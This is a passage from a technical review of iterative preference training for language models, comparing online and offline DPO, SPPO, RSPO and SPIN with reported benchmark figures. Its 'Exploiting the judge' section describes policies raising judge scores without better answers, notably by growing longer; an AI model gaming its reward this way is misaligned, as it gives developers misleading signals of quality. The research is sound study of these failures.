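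The results also fit a simpler explanation, that both stored data and the model's own samples can have gaps in coverage. Stored data may not include the model's current mistakes, while a weak model's samples may not include good answers. If one in 50 of a model's responses is good, five samples will include a good one only about 10% of the time. Otherwise, the judge can only choose the least bad response.

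Sun and colleagues' practical test is similar. PairRM compares the model's responses with the stored ones, and the developer trains on whichever kind wins more often. The model's own responses won 62% of these comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr-7B and 23% for Phi-2. These results correctly predicted which data would work better in the first round of training. The test failed for Zephyr-7B after a round of training on its own responses. Its responses then won 58% of the comparisons, but training on the stored responses worked better in the second round.

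### Exploiting the judge

A policy trained against a judge can raise its score without improving its answers. Tang and colleagues measured this by scoring each policy with the large preference model that had supplied the original labels. As training moved the policy away from the starting model, the win rate rose and then fell. The smaller preference model used for online training also became less accurate, because the new responses grew less similar to its training data. Offline training showed the same rise and fall, with a lower peak.

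Training with a judge can also improve one ability at the expense of another. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO on chat alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and math together, with the answer checker labelling the math, raised accuracy to 57.3% and gave slightly better chat results than training on chat alone.

Length is the easiest form of reward exploitation to measure. Reward models often prefer longer answers, and Lanchantin's chat models grew more verbose during online and semi-online training. The team left this bias in the reward and used a length-adjusted score to choose among saved models. The very short math answers that appeared with a fixed reference model had a different cause. Shorter answers were more often correct early in training, and an unstable run could take the resulting shift toward short answers to an extreme.

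*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports results over several rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with PairRM as the judge. SPPO is the self-play method that trains on win rates. RSPO adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with the average answer length in characters in parentheses.

| Round | Iterative DPO | SPPO | RSPO |
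|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.1% (1,676) | 17.1% (1,676) | 17.1% (1,676) |
| 1 | 23.8% (1,723) | 24.8% (1,855) | 23.2% (1,763) |
| 2 | 24.2% (2,028) | 26.9% (2,019) | 27.9% (1,992) |
| 3 | 22.3% (2,189) | 28.5% (2,163) | 35.4% (2,286) |

Iterative DPO's answers grew 31% longer over three rounds, and its score fell in the third. SPPO was still improving in the third round, but when the RSPO team ran it for nine rounds, no later round scored higher. RSPO adds a penalty that SPPO lacks, which made the third-round score much better, but answers still grew longer. The RSPO team had tuned the penalty's type and strength.

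Other methods also stop improving after about as many rounds. DICE, for example, did not keep improving beyond three. Training repeatedly on stored preference pairs can fail sooner. In the DICE experiments, a second round of offline DPO cut Zephyr-7B's win rate from 13.4% to 5.0%, though Llama-3-8B improved slightly.

### Loss of variety

Judge-labelled training can also make a model's responses more alike. If two answers are almost equally good, the judge may still favor one consistently, and repeated rounds turn that small preference into a large difference in how likely the model is to produce each answer.

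Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it. On math, entropy fell sharply in semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO. It fell less on chat. Adding a reward for entropy did not reliably prevent the fall. They could not tell whether entropy also fell in offline DPO, because the rollouts they measured came from the starting model.

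The *RSPO* experiments used self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's responses overlap with one another. SPPO's score rose only from 0.751 to 0.758 between the first and third rounds, too little to show a real loss of variety. With a reverse KL penalty, the score fell from 0.747 to 0.691, so the responses became more varied, even though this penalty often reduces variety. *RSPO* suggests that the original model already had several good ways to answer, and that staying close to it preserved them.

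### Which of these problems SPIN shares

SPIN has no judge for the model to exploit. The closest equivalent is for the model to learn superficial features of the expert answers, such as their formatting. Because the expert answers are fixed, a feature stops earning a reward on average once the model shows it as often as the experts do. In contrast, a reward model that prefers long answers keeps rewarding the model for making them longer.

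The same reasoning applies to length. SPIN's target is the experts' distribution of lengths, so its objective doesn't inherently favor ever-longer answers. But if the experts' answers are somewhat longer than the model's, training with a small $\lambda$ may make the model's answers longer than the experts'.

SPIN can lose variety for a different reason. Its dataset usually has only one expert answer per prompt. DPO's tendency to memorize random labels also matters for SPIN, which uses the same log-ratio reward and labels some good rollouts as bad.

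In both approaches, gains can reverse after a few rounds. SPIN peaked in its third round in several experiments, and iterative DPO and SPPO came close to doing the same here. SPIN uses no judge, so a bad judge cannot be the only cause. A penalty for moving away from the starting model may help in both cases, as it does in RSPO and is meant to do in α-SPIN.

SPIN has an advantage when the model is weak. Every pair contains an expert answer, so the model does not have to produce a good response before it can learn from one. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the expert answer matters most early in training, and that a judge and the model's own responses become more useful later.

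None of these experiments varies how often SPIN refreshes its rollouts. The success of online DPO does not show that SPIN should refresh more often, because SPIN with a refresh at every step is SFT with extra noise. The nearest evidence comes from DITTO, which keeps its reference model fixed and did worse when it sampled every response at the start instead of at intervals. That result favors some refreshing over none but does not identify the best interval. A direct test would keep the expert data, $\lambda$ and the number of updates the same, vary only the synchronization interval, and include SFT as a baseline.
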